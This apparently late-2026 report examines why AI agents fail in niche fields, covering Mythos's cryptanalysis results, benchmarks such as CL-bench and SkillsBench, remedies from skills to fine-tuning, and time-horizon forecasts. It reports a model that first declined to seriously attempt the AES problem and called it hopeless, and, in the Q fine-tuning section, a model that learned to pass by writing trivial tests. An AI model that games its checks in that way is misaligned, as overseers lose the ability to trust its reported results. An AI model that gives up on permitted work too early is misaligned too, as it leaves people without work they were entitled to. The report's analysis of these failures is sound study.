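The attack still poses no practical threat. The attacker would need the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take about 1.3 million billion years at a billion messages a second. The attack also doesn't extend to the full ten rounds.

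### A model that gave up too early

In its first runs, Mythos would not seriously attempt the AES problem. It reported that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher, and it suggested a different target.

The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Mythos then rewrote its harness to search for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher suggested trying seven, and sent only three more substantive messages while the model looked for its main idea. In these, the researcher first told it to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, then refused its proposal to switch to another cipher, and finally asked for "proper research" rather than easy results. Mythos thought of the Möbius Bridge within days. By the time it had refined the attack, it had produced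 about a billion tokens.

These messages contained no cryptography, so the researcher did not supply technical knowledge the model lacked. Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a test understates a model's ability because the tester has not found the instructions, tools or budget that would bring it out. Some earlier failures in cryptography were probably due partly to the models' unwillingness to keep trying. In Fluri and colleagues' tests, for instance, most models stopped attacking a design once they had judged it secure.

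However, the messages did contain some research judgement. The researcher decided that seven-round AES was worth attacking and that an easier result would not be enough. Models have been poor at judging research proposals, so this judgement may have mattered more than the length of the messages suggests.

The successful run also had a better harness and a much larger budget, and Anthropic reports no comparison run with the same budget but without the encouragement. Testing all 191 tasks in CryptanalysisBench this way would cost about $19 million at $100,000 each, so benchmark scores will usually understate what a determined and well-funded user can achieve.

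One agent working on HAWK also gave up too early, rejecting the key idea as infeasible before a second agent found a way to make it work. Alone, the first agent might have reported that HAWK was secure. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues more generally that models stall on nontrivial cryptanalysis without supporting systems, such as close links to mathematical solvers and reproducible checkpoints.

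### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October, a Claude model answered a historical question about cryptography that people had failed to answer for years. Many signature systems rely on elliptic curves, which are equations with carefully chosen constants. For the standard curves that NIST adopted in 2000, a published procedure derives one of the constants from a number called a seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some cryptographers worried about why it hadn't.

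Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the usual story, in which Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, recalled that the seeds came from hashing a humorous sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Others tried to find the sentence, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for it.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research model without mentioning this theory, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not a sentence. Someone had started the generator from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

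Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, so a program can easily try every possible starting time. The hard part was suspecting that particular generator, which required familiarity with ordinary 1990s programming practice more than advanced mathematics. The result is therefore weak evidence of skill at breaking ciphers.

It is more interesting as a case of unwritten knowledge. People worked from an insider's recollection that was wrong. The model may have done better partly because nobody had told it what to look for.

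The answer was also easy to check. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure, and it reproduced the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a chance match is practically impossible. The explanation isn't quite complete, because the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has worked out why the others are missing.

### Attacks that run and attacks on paper

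Anthropic could check the HAWK attack just as easily, by running it against newly generated keys. The seven-round AES attack is too slow to run, so people had to check the argument.

Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and Anthropic estimates that its staff spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the claim and write the paper. Specialists would probably have been faster, but there aren't many of them.

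Mythos has since produced attacks on other shortened ciphers. Two of them can run.

| Target | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos | Can it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, at its smallest size | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations | Yes |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Needed 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200–800 times faster | No |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | Needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages | Under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer | Yes |
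| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Needed over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages | Practical, but Anthropic gives no cost | Yes |

LEA is a cipher for small devices and part of an international standard. Anthropic announced the attack on LEA before it had finished studying it, and did not yet know exactly how many messages the attack needed or why some keys were harder to recover. Anthropic was still more confident in this result than it had been in the AES one because the attack recovered randomly chosen keys.

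*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* calls cryptanalysis "uniquely suited to autonomous intelligence" because a program can check results immediately. That is true of the results on HAWK and LEA but not of the one on seven-round AES. An agent can test parts of such an attack by computer, as Mythos did with the attack's central idea, but a person still has to judge whether the parts fit together and whether the estimate of the resources needed is right.

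Human checking is likely to become the bottleneck. A model can produce plausible attacks much faster than experts can read them, and many will contain mistakes. Anthropic expects academic cryptography to face the same problem as software maintainers, who already receive more AI-found bugs than they can process.

Models may be able to do some of the checking. Aumasson asked them to look for errors in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them. A flawed proof doesn't necessarily mean the result is false, but published human work evidently needs more checking too. Aumasson also wants researchers to describe their attacks in a common formal framework. This would make machine checking easier, though someone would still have to check that the formal statement described the intended attack.

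### Why symmetric ciphers may hold

Three days after the HAWK announcement, Aumasson, who co-designed the hash function BLAKE3, argued that language models would not break established symmetric designs, including hash functions and ciphers such as AES. His main reason is that these designs have very little mathematical structure to exploit. He quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes symmetric ciphers as "very messy" and robust, and doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence would change this.

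BLAKE3 is essentially a long series of additions, rotations of binary digits, and XORs. XOR combines two binary numbers one digit at a time without carrying, so 3 XOR 1 is 2, while 3 + 1 is 4. A pattern that survives addition tends not to survive XOR, and vice versa. After enough rounds of both, the calculation should have no description simpler than itself. HAWK, by contrast, depended on a lattice that turned out to have a useful symmetry.

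Aumasson gives four other reasons:

- Cryptographers have good security arguments for the way these designs combine their basic parts.
- Most known attacks are variants of differential cryptanalysis, which studies how a chosen change in the input affects the output. Researchers have explored this territory thoroughly, so a completely new type of attack is unlikely.
- Finding useful patterns often requires experiments, because cryptanalysts may detect a bias without knowing what causes it.
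- The designs have survived thousands of hours of attempts to break them, many of them unpublished because they failed.

The argument about experiments is the least convincing, because agents can run experiments at length and did so in the AES work. The LEA attack challenges his position better. LEA also mixes addition, rotation and XOR, yet Mythos turned an infeasible attack on 13 rounds into one that takes under an hour. The remaining 11 rounds may be more than enough protection, but models can evidently make large advances against messy ciphers that have had less attention than AES.

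The evidence so far on AES itself favours Aumasson. Mythos used about $100,000 and a billion tokens on a shortened version of the cipher, and made an infeasible attack somewhat easier but still infeasible. Anthropic reports improvements of less than a factor of ten on existing attacks against other heavily studied designs, including the hash function SHA-1 and the cipher Salsa20.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

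Public-key systems need more mathematical structure than symmetric ciphers, because the holder of the private key must be able to reverse a calculation that nobody else can. The extra structure gives an attacker more to exploit.

Until December, the published successes against deployed public-key systems were engineering achievements. In September, AI coding agents helped factor two RSA challenge numbers of record size, first one of 862 bits and then one of 896. Birch points out that they did this by adapting an existing algorithm to run on many graphics processors, and that real systems use 2,048-bit keys. He concluded on October 22 that nothing in widespread use had been broken.

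Less than six weeks later, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affected some systems in current use. Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that the weaknesses were mathematical. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

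Neither company has named the algorithms. The NSA recommends post-quantum standards that replace public-key methods and would not repair a cipher such as AES, so the problem is almost certainly in public-key cryptography. Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

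This casts doubt on Aumasson's confident prediction in July that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme, since elliptic curves are as established as any. The severity of the weaknesses is still secret, so it is unclear how wrong he was. His more detailed argument about symmetric ciphers is unaffected.

The December discoveries could be stronger evidence of ability than the HAWK result, because researchers have spent much longer studying the cryptography in everyday use than they have studying HAWK. But the joint statement leaves out how much the models did on their own, how many attempts they needed and whether the human researchers were specialists. The statement is therefore good evidence that AI can help people make discoveries at the highest level of the field, but weaker evidence of what an agent can do alone.

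### When failure is the right answer

Mythos failed to break the full version of AES, which may be impossible for anyone to break. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that standard definitions of security already cover attackers who use AI, because the definitions cover every efficient method of attack.

However, cryptographers usually don't know whether a cipher meets such a definition. They rely on assumptions that certain problems are hard, and trust an assumption more when many people have failed to refute it. Before July, an agent's failure to weaken HAWK would have seemed to reflect a sound design. Mythos's first assessment of shortened AES also sounded like sensible expert opinion, but it was too pessimistic.

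An agent's failure to find a flaw is informative only if one knows how often it finds flaws that exist. Suppose a design has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and the agent finds such flaws half the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 5%. If the agent instead finds 96% of such flaws, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.4%.

Mythos 5 broke about 96% of the designs with published attacks when it had 16 hours for each. Its success rate would be far lower on designs like AES, because any flaw that specialists have missed for decades is probably much harder to find than the published ones. Designs with recently discovered flaws make better tests, provided the model has not seen the attack. HAWK could be such a test for models whose training data ended before July.

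Agents can also produce direct evidence that a design is secure. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on four papers that Anthropic released on November 30, based on work by an internal Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on the post-quantum standards, but the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

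### Successes that companies publish and those they withhold

Companies choose which discoveries to announce, which limits what can be concluded from their successes. But one confirmed attack is enough to refute the claim that agents can't do original cryptanalysis, however many other attempts failed. HAWK's designers have confirmed the attack on their scheme.

The number of failures does matter for estimating how often agents succeed. Anthropic describes its two main results as the strongest attacks it had found, and mentions some weaker ones, but doesn't say how many targets it tried. If an agent had a 10% chance of success on each target, a company that tried 20 targets would have an 88% chance of finding at least one attack to announce. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the agent succeeds rarely or nearly every time.

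Fluri and colleagues' benchmark counts failures as well as successes. Given two hours for each design, the best model they tested broke fewer than one in ten of the full-strength designs that had no known practical attack, mostly by exploiting coding errors. Nobody knows how many of the failures were avoidable. They describe the harder parts of the benchmark as far from saturated. The public evidence as of December suggests that agents sometimes make important discoveries in cryptography but usually fail when asked to break an arbitrary unbroken design.

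Secrecy creates the opposite bias. Birch noticed in October that none of the 376 mathematical papers OpenAI had released was about cryptography. He asked why a company that could break important systems would tell anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have now confirmed that they were holding back at least some discoveries while they consulted the US government. The public record may therefore exaggerate how reliable agents are while understating the best they have done.

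For two weeks in November, people on social media spread false claims that AI had broken RSA. Cryptographers responded by forming the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess reported advances (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). According to *What AI Cannot Solve*, the group has 21 members.

A company with a practical attack could prove to such a group that it works without revealing the method. The reviewers would generate new key pairs and keep the private keys secret, and the company would try to recover them. If the attack were too slow to run, the reviewers would have to see the argument and might need weeks to check it, as Anthropic's researchers did with AES.

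## Whether documents, tools and further training close the gap

On ciphers with published attacks, the strongest model gained more from extra hours than from a description of the attack. Comparisons like this can help distinguish between the four explanations, because each implies a different remedy: the missing text, practice exercises, an insider's notes, or more time and better tools.

A remedy can also work without supplying knowledge the agent lacked. A second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, and written instructions can help an agent plan better even if it already knew every fact in them. The most informative experiments therefore keep the model and the tasks the same and compare several kinds of help.

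### Documents in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to put the missing document in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 collections of material that models were very unlikely to have seen in training. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real documents, and chose others that were very new or obscure. A model solved under 1% of the tasks without the material. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models tested with it, solved only 23.7%.

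In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asked it to launch an urgent delivery with a command that didn't exist. It correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out the drone's number, the destination and a mandatory airspace request, all of which were in the prompt.

The low scores partly reflect strict grading. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model must meet all of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, a July follow-up by Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), reported that GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the individual requirements but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. The paper separated requirements about what an answer states from requirements about local rules, such as prescribed formats and checks. For example, a document may define the exact warning that a log must contain whenever an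 event number is missing, and a model can notice the missing number but still leave out the warning.

Local rules made up 55.4% of all requirements. Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of these rules to the supplied text, while a reader could infer only 23.3% from the question alone. The models were therefore given nearly all the local rules, but they often failed to apply them.

The best of twelve existing methods for searching the text, reorganising it or checking answers raised the score by less than one point. The methods' published scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks, so the test could have missed a gain of two or three points. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1% when it first listed the local rules, then answered, checked its draft against the list and repaired it. A list made for a different task lowered the score below the baseline, so the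 extra computation can't explain the gain. The model still failed 72% of the tasks even though its lists covered 94.4% of the local rules that the grader checked.

This weakness also appears outside specialised subjects. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Kimi K3 and GPT-6-Luna, on a companion benchmark made from everyday material such as group chats and fitness logs. The models solved 14.6% of the tasks on average. In one task, a user pasted in 50 chess games and mentioned not being comfortable with chess notation. When the user asked for better moves two turns later, all four models answered in chess notation. Making the models turn each request into a list of questions before answering raised the average to 21.0%, using about four model calls per task.

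Scores on CL-bench have risen only slightly. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports a top score of 27.6% for Hy4-preview in a September comparison, followed by 27.0% for Kimi K3. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 and Claude Fable. It uses the same grading model as Dou and colleagues, which matters because *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports only 3.7% for GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 as the grader. CL-bench tests models without tools, so an agent that could reread the document and test its output might do better.

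### Searching for the right paper

In retrieval, the agent or its harness searches for relevant text and puts the best matches in the prompt. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *KryptoPilot* that agents fail at hard cryptography puzzles mainly because the text they retrieve isn't detailed enough, rather than because they reason badly.

In one test, GPT-5.1 attempted nine capture-the-flag challenges that each relied on a technique from a research paper, with one attempt per challenge under each of three conditions. Its reasoning was right on two challenges with no paper, four with the abstract and all nine with the full paper. On one challenge, the model reasoned correctly with no paper but went wrong when given the abstract.

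Writing the attack was harder than understanding it. Another language model rated the code against reference solutions, and the average rating rose from 9% with no paper to 13% with the abstract and 50% with the full paper. On two challenges, the rating was only 10% and 15% even with the full paper. Judging by the logs, the model that wrote the code tended to rewrite complicated algorithms instead of using existing libraries, and introduced subtle errors.

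The selection of these nine challenges favours the thin-data explanation, because Liu and colleagues picked puzzles that depended on a particular paper and then supplied it. Their test on 52 cryptography challenges from past contests is more representative. The complete agent, KryptoPilot, solved 29, and a version without the research component solved 26. With one attempt for each version, that difference could easily be due to chance. Detailed papers can evidently determine whether an agent solves a particular problem, but most of KryptoPilot's successes didn't need its research component.

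Retrieval is cheap enough that even a small benefit may be worthwhile. KryptoPilot solved 18 of 18 easier challenges at an average cost of about eight cents.

### Packaged skills

Unlike a manual, which describes a subject, a skill tells an agent how to do a type of task. It is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, templates or worked examples, that the agent can open when needed. The instructions in public skills have a median length of only about 1,200 tokens, so creating a skill mainly takes the writer's time.

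*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills. People wrote each skill for a general class of problem, and reviewers rejected any that contained a task's answer. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but the gains differed greatly between fields.

| Field | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
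| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to training data that contains many more procedures for programming and mathematics than for processing scientific signals. That is plausible, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, notes that fields may also differ in how strict the tests are and how well the skills are written. The overall gain from skills is probably larger than it would be in typical work, because the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, agents with skills did no better in finance than agents without skills did in software engineering.

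Compact and standard-length skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. This fits the CL-bench results, in which models overlooked rules scattered through long texts. Agents scored lower with skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because the instructions prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure.

Three systems scored 8 to 12 points lower when they wrote their own skills first than when they had none. This may be because agents can't supply the missing knowledge themselves, but some also never opened the files they had written, and writing them used up effort. *Skill∞* (2026) reported a similar drop, from 45.5% with no skills to 42.9% with self-written ones. However, agents scored 60.7% with skills optimised by its automatic method, compared with 56.4% with skills written by people, so an expert's unwritten knowledge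 may not be the only source of a good procedure.

The agent also has to choose the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load and when the useful skills were mixed with irrelevant ones. A company that gives its agent a few well-labelled skills should therefore expect more benefit than one that gives its agent thousands.

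### Tools that report errors

A specialised tool, such as a compiler or simulator, can show an agent where its attempt went wrong. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared such feedback with written help in Idris, a programming language whose compiler checks unusually detailed properties of a program. GitHub has 2,275 Idris repositories and about 24 million for Python. GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 Python exercises on the first attempt, but only 22 of 56 in Idris. The researchers then tried each of the following on the Idris exercises GPT-5 had failed.

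| Help for the failed exercises | Total solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests from the exercise website, up to five rounds | 27 |
| GPT-5's own guide to common errors | 30 |
| Passages from an Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

The manual helped, as the thin-data explanation predicts, but compiler errors helped far more. Most corrections on the harder exercises were to code that wouldn't compile. Once a program compiled, it usually needed few further changes to pass the tests. GPT-5 could evidently solve most of the problems but had trouble writing the solutions in valid Idris.

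The compiler condition allowed more rounds, which may account for some of its advantage. But with website feedback alone, GPT-5 solved no more exercises in five rounds than in one, so extra rounds are unlikely to be the main reason. A fairer test of the manual would have combined it with the compiler. It would also have included a second attempt with no help, since some of the smaller gains could come from luck.

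Microsoft's *AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025) gives similar practical advice. In one of the company's projects, models still invented constructs after receiving a language's grammar, so someone had to run the code through a validator and return the errors. For Bicep, its language for setting up cloud services, Microsoft also built a server where an agent can look up valid resource types and properties instead of guessing them.

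A tool can also do work that the agent does unreliably. For this reason, KryptoPilot's instructions point it to tested cryptographic libraries. A helper library did such work for some of the weaker agents on Brainfuck tasks.

### Fine-tuning on text and solved examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on material from the field to put that knowledge into its weights. *Technical Report* (2025), from the bank Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect, describes fine-tuning models for Q, a terse language that financial firms use to analyse market data. The team trained open Qwen-2.5 models first on raw Q code and documentation, then on solved problems, and finally by reinforcement learning. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 59% of test problems on the first attempt, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4, which was the best general model the team tested but is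 now well out of date.

The team tested the first two stages, separately and together, on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. After training on Q text alone, it solved between 4 and 9 of the 136 test problems. After training on solved problems alone, it solved 63, and after both, only 51. The lower score may be noise, or it may reflect the style of the test, since the problems were translated Python exercises and the raw text contained Q as practitioners write it. The team had the impression that the models trained only on raw text often gave better answers to ordinary questions about Q.

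These results suggest that examples of the task matter more than additional text about the field, at least for test scores. But the text corpus was tiny, at about 1.6 million tokens, and it also helped the team translate problems into Q. They had been using a model to do this and keeping the solutions that passed their tests, but it stalled on the harder problems until they trained it on raw Q code.

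The computing was modest, with the first two stages taking up to about 200 chip-hours for the largest model. Building the data was harder, because at first the same model wrote both the solutions and the tests, and it learned to pass by writing trivial tests. The team had to separate the two jobs and review the results by hand.

Fine-tuning can also improve how well a model uses documents. AllSpark Team took 3,515 public documents and had a model change the names and numbers in them so that questions about them could not be answered from memory. Other steps generated questions and answers that depended on the altered text. Training on 9,625 of these examples raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 22.8%. No person wrote any of the examples, whereas experts spent roughly 10,000 hours on CL-bench. The model also improved on several general tests, but its recall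 of facts got slightly worse. Models therefore seem to fail to use supplied knowledge partly because they lack suitable training, as the second explanation would predict.

### Reinforcement learning in the domain

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. In the Q project, it helped the larger models but generally lowered the scores of the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. AllSpark Team found that reinforcement learning alone raised CL-bench scores from 13.7% to 16.9%. After fine-tuning, it raised them from 22.8% to 24.6%. The team suggests that the fine-tuned model met most of a task's requirements often enough to learn from its attempts.

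Hardware engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, which are much rarer than Python, but a simulator can check the code. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) tested two versions of the open model K2-Think on such code before and after this training. Reinforcement learning raised their success rates on a single attempt from 64.5% to 71.8% and from 67.1% to 73.1%. Both also improved when they had five or ten attempts, so training did more than make them choose their usual best answer more often. But Yue and colleagues found that models without this training caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so ten may be too few to show whether the K2-Think models gained new abilities.

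Specialised training can still let a small model compete with much larger ones. *ChipMATE* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on two hardware benchmarks, though it lost to them on two others. But success on short exercises may not carry over to industrial design. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) notes that systems score above 95% on the most widely used Verilog test, whose solutions average 16 lines. It cites a best published result of 33.6% on code-generation problems that Nvidia's engineers wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, achieved that result, so newer models probably do better.

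A company that trains an expensive specialised model can also quickly lose its advantage to the next general one. On *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in a specialised language for business-management software, recent models resolved about four times as many tasks as GPT-4.1. Their developers may have trained them on similar work, so the improvement doesn't show why earlier models failed.

### Using remedies as tests

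A team that wants to know why its agent fails can try the cheaper remedies first, changing one thing at a time. It should keep the model, tasks and budget the same, and give the agent a second attempt without help to measure how much of any improvement is luck. To test written help, the team can compare it with irrelevant text of the same length. A remedy that helps with every kind of failure can't be used to tell them apart, so the table gives the result that would count against each diagnosis.

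| Observed failure | Likely cause | Remedy that would test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents commands or mistakes a rare method for a famous one | Thin training data | Supply a short reference or the full paper | The agent has the correct information and makes the same mistakes |
| The agent overlooks a rule that is already in its documents | Poor use of supplied text | Have it list the rules before it starts, then check its work against them | A list of rules from another task helps just as much |
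| The agent knows the method and succeeds occasionally, and a program can check the result | Missing training signal | Train the same model on exercises and test it on new problems | Scores rise only on problems like those in training |
| The work meets public standards, but an insider sees at once that it is wrong | Private or unwritten knowledge | Add a short skill that the insider wrote | A skill written from public sources helps just as much |
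| The agent has the right idea but makes slips or runs out of time | Length and laborious detail | Give it more time, a checker or a working library | It still fails when the same work is split into short steps |
| The agent stops early and reports that the task is impossible | Poor instructions or unwillingness to continue | Keep the budget the same and tell it to continue | It uses the whole budget and gets no further |

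## What the pattern implies for the course of AI capability

A team with a failing agent can try these remedies itself. But in most niche fields nobody will try them for a while, so what agents can do there depends on how models improve in general. Suppose, for example, that no AI company has ever built exercises for railway signalling design.

One forecast is that agents will improve in niche domains as they have in common ones, but later. Each new general model is better than the last at reading documents, planning and checking its work, so agents would improve at signalling with every release. In some months or years, they would be as good at signalling as they are at software today.

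Another forecast is that agents will improve in each domain only when someone pays to train models for it. This extends the argument that reinforcement learning needs checkable exercises. Agents would then stay about as good at railway signalling as they are now through successive general releases, and improve quickly once a railway or a data supplier paid for signalling exercises.

Patel's view implies instead that some domains would stay out of reach until models learn on the job. Until then, agents would get better at self-contained tasks, such as checking a track plan against published rules, but they could not replace an engineer who has spent years learning how particular lines and contractors behave.

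More than one of these could be right, for different fields or for different tasks in the same field.

### Calculating the delay

Time horizons make the idea of a delay precise. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) relates an agent's chance of success to the length of a task. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses, the formula is:

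P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 23% of four-hour tasks and 8% of 16-hour tasks.

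Suppose agents' horizon in signalling is one sixteenth of their horizon in software, and both double every *d* months. The signalling horizon then needs four doublings to reach software's present level, so it trails by 4*d* months. If the doubling time is four months, as METR estimated for software since 2024, the delay is a constant 16 months.

The delay changes if the two fields grow at different rates. Let the niche's horizon start at 1/*R* of software's and double every *D* months. It then reaches the level that software reaches in month *m* after a delay, in months, of:

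*D*·log₂*R* + *m*(*D*/*d* − 1)

The table applies this to a niche that starts at one sixteenth, with software doubling every four months.

| Niche's doubling time | Delay in reaching software's level today | Delay in reaching software's level two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 56 months |
| 20 months | 80 months | 176 months |

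Niches that start equally far behind could end up six months or nearly 15 years behind, depending on how fast they grow.

Growth rates are measured better than the horizons themselves, at least for software. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size in one field's horizon changes the delay by about five months.

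The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If other fields are similar, AI could seem to be catching up in a niche while its horizon there is in the easy range, and then slow down.

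### Horizons in different domains

METR's 2025 comparison used nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. For computer use, in which an agent operates websites and ordinary programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind. This is consistent with the formula, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at four months each. Self-driving horizons doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

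Computer use is the best evidence here for the delay forecast, because it started far behind programming and improved about as fast. But METR warns that benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. None of the nine benchmarks covers a field that developers had clearly ignored, so the progress may have come from training aimed at each domain. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving and it still improved slowest, which is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, in which more investment brings faster progress. However, driving systems work very differently from language-model agents, so they are a poor guide to how those agents will improve.

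Software horizons were around 100 minutes in March 2025, so if the two-year delay holds, computer use should reach that level in about spring 2027. It may be hard to tell whether the delay has held. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), a test of computer use, found that 76% of the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people find easy. Agents often failed the easy tasks because they had trouble seeing the screen and interacting with it. The paper concludes that trends from software carry over only partly to computer use.

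In November 2026, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* still cited METR's 2025 figures for computer use. Newer estimates exist for fields close to software. In cybersecurity, UK AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months before Claude Mythos, depending on which single model it excludes. This is close to METR's figure for software.

METR also updated its test that month, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes models as improving fast and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

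Models did worse on the tasks that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The paid-training forecast predicts this weakness on work that no program can score. But a single round of tests can't show whether models are improving at such work, and the delay forecast allows for models to be far behind in a field and still improving.

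### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work than METR's tasks, with real freelance projects in areas such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

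The harness had improved too, which accounts for some of the rise to 15.8%. Agents in the newer runs had up to 24 hours per project and could use more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work before submission.

The Center for AI Safety gives examples of the results but doesn't report success rates for each type of work. Fable 5 made the best AI versions of a ring, an animated advertisement and a floor plan, but a client would not have accepted any of them as finished. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

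On these projects, agents' success doesn't fall as the work takes people longer. The agents couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center therefore doesn't calculate time horizons, and for much freelance work nobody can state a delay in the way the formula requires. Agents may still improve at every kind of project as models get better.

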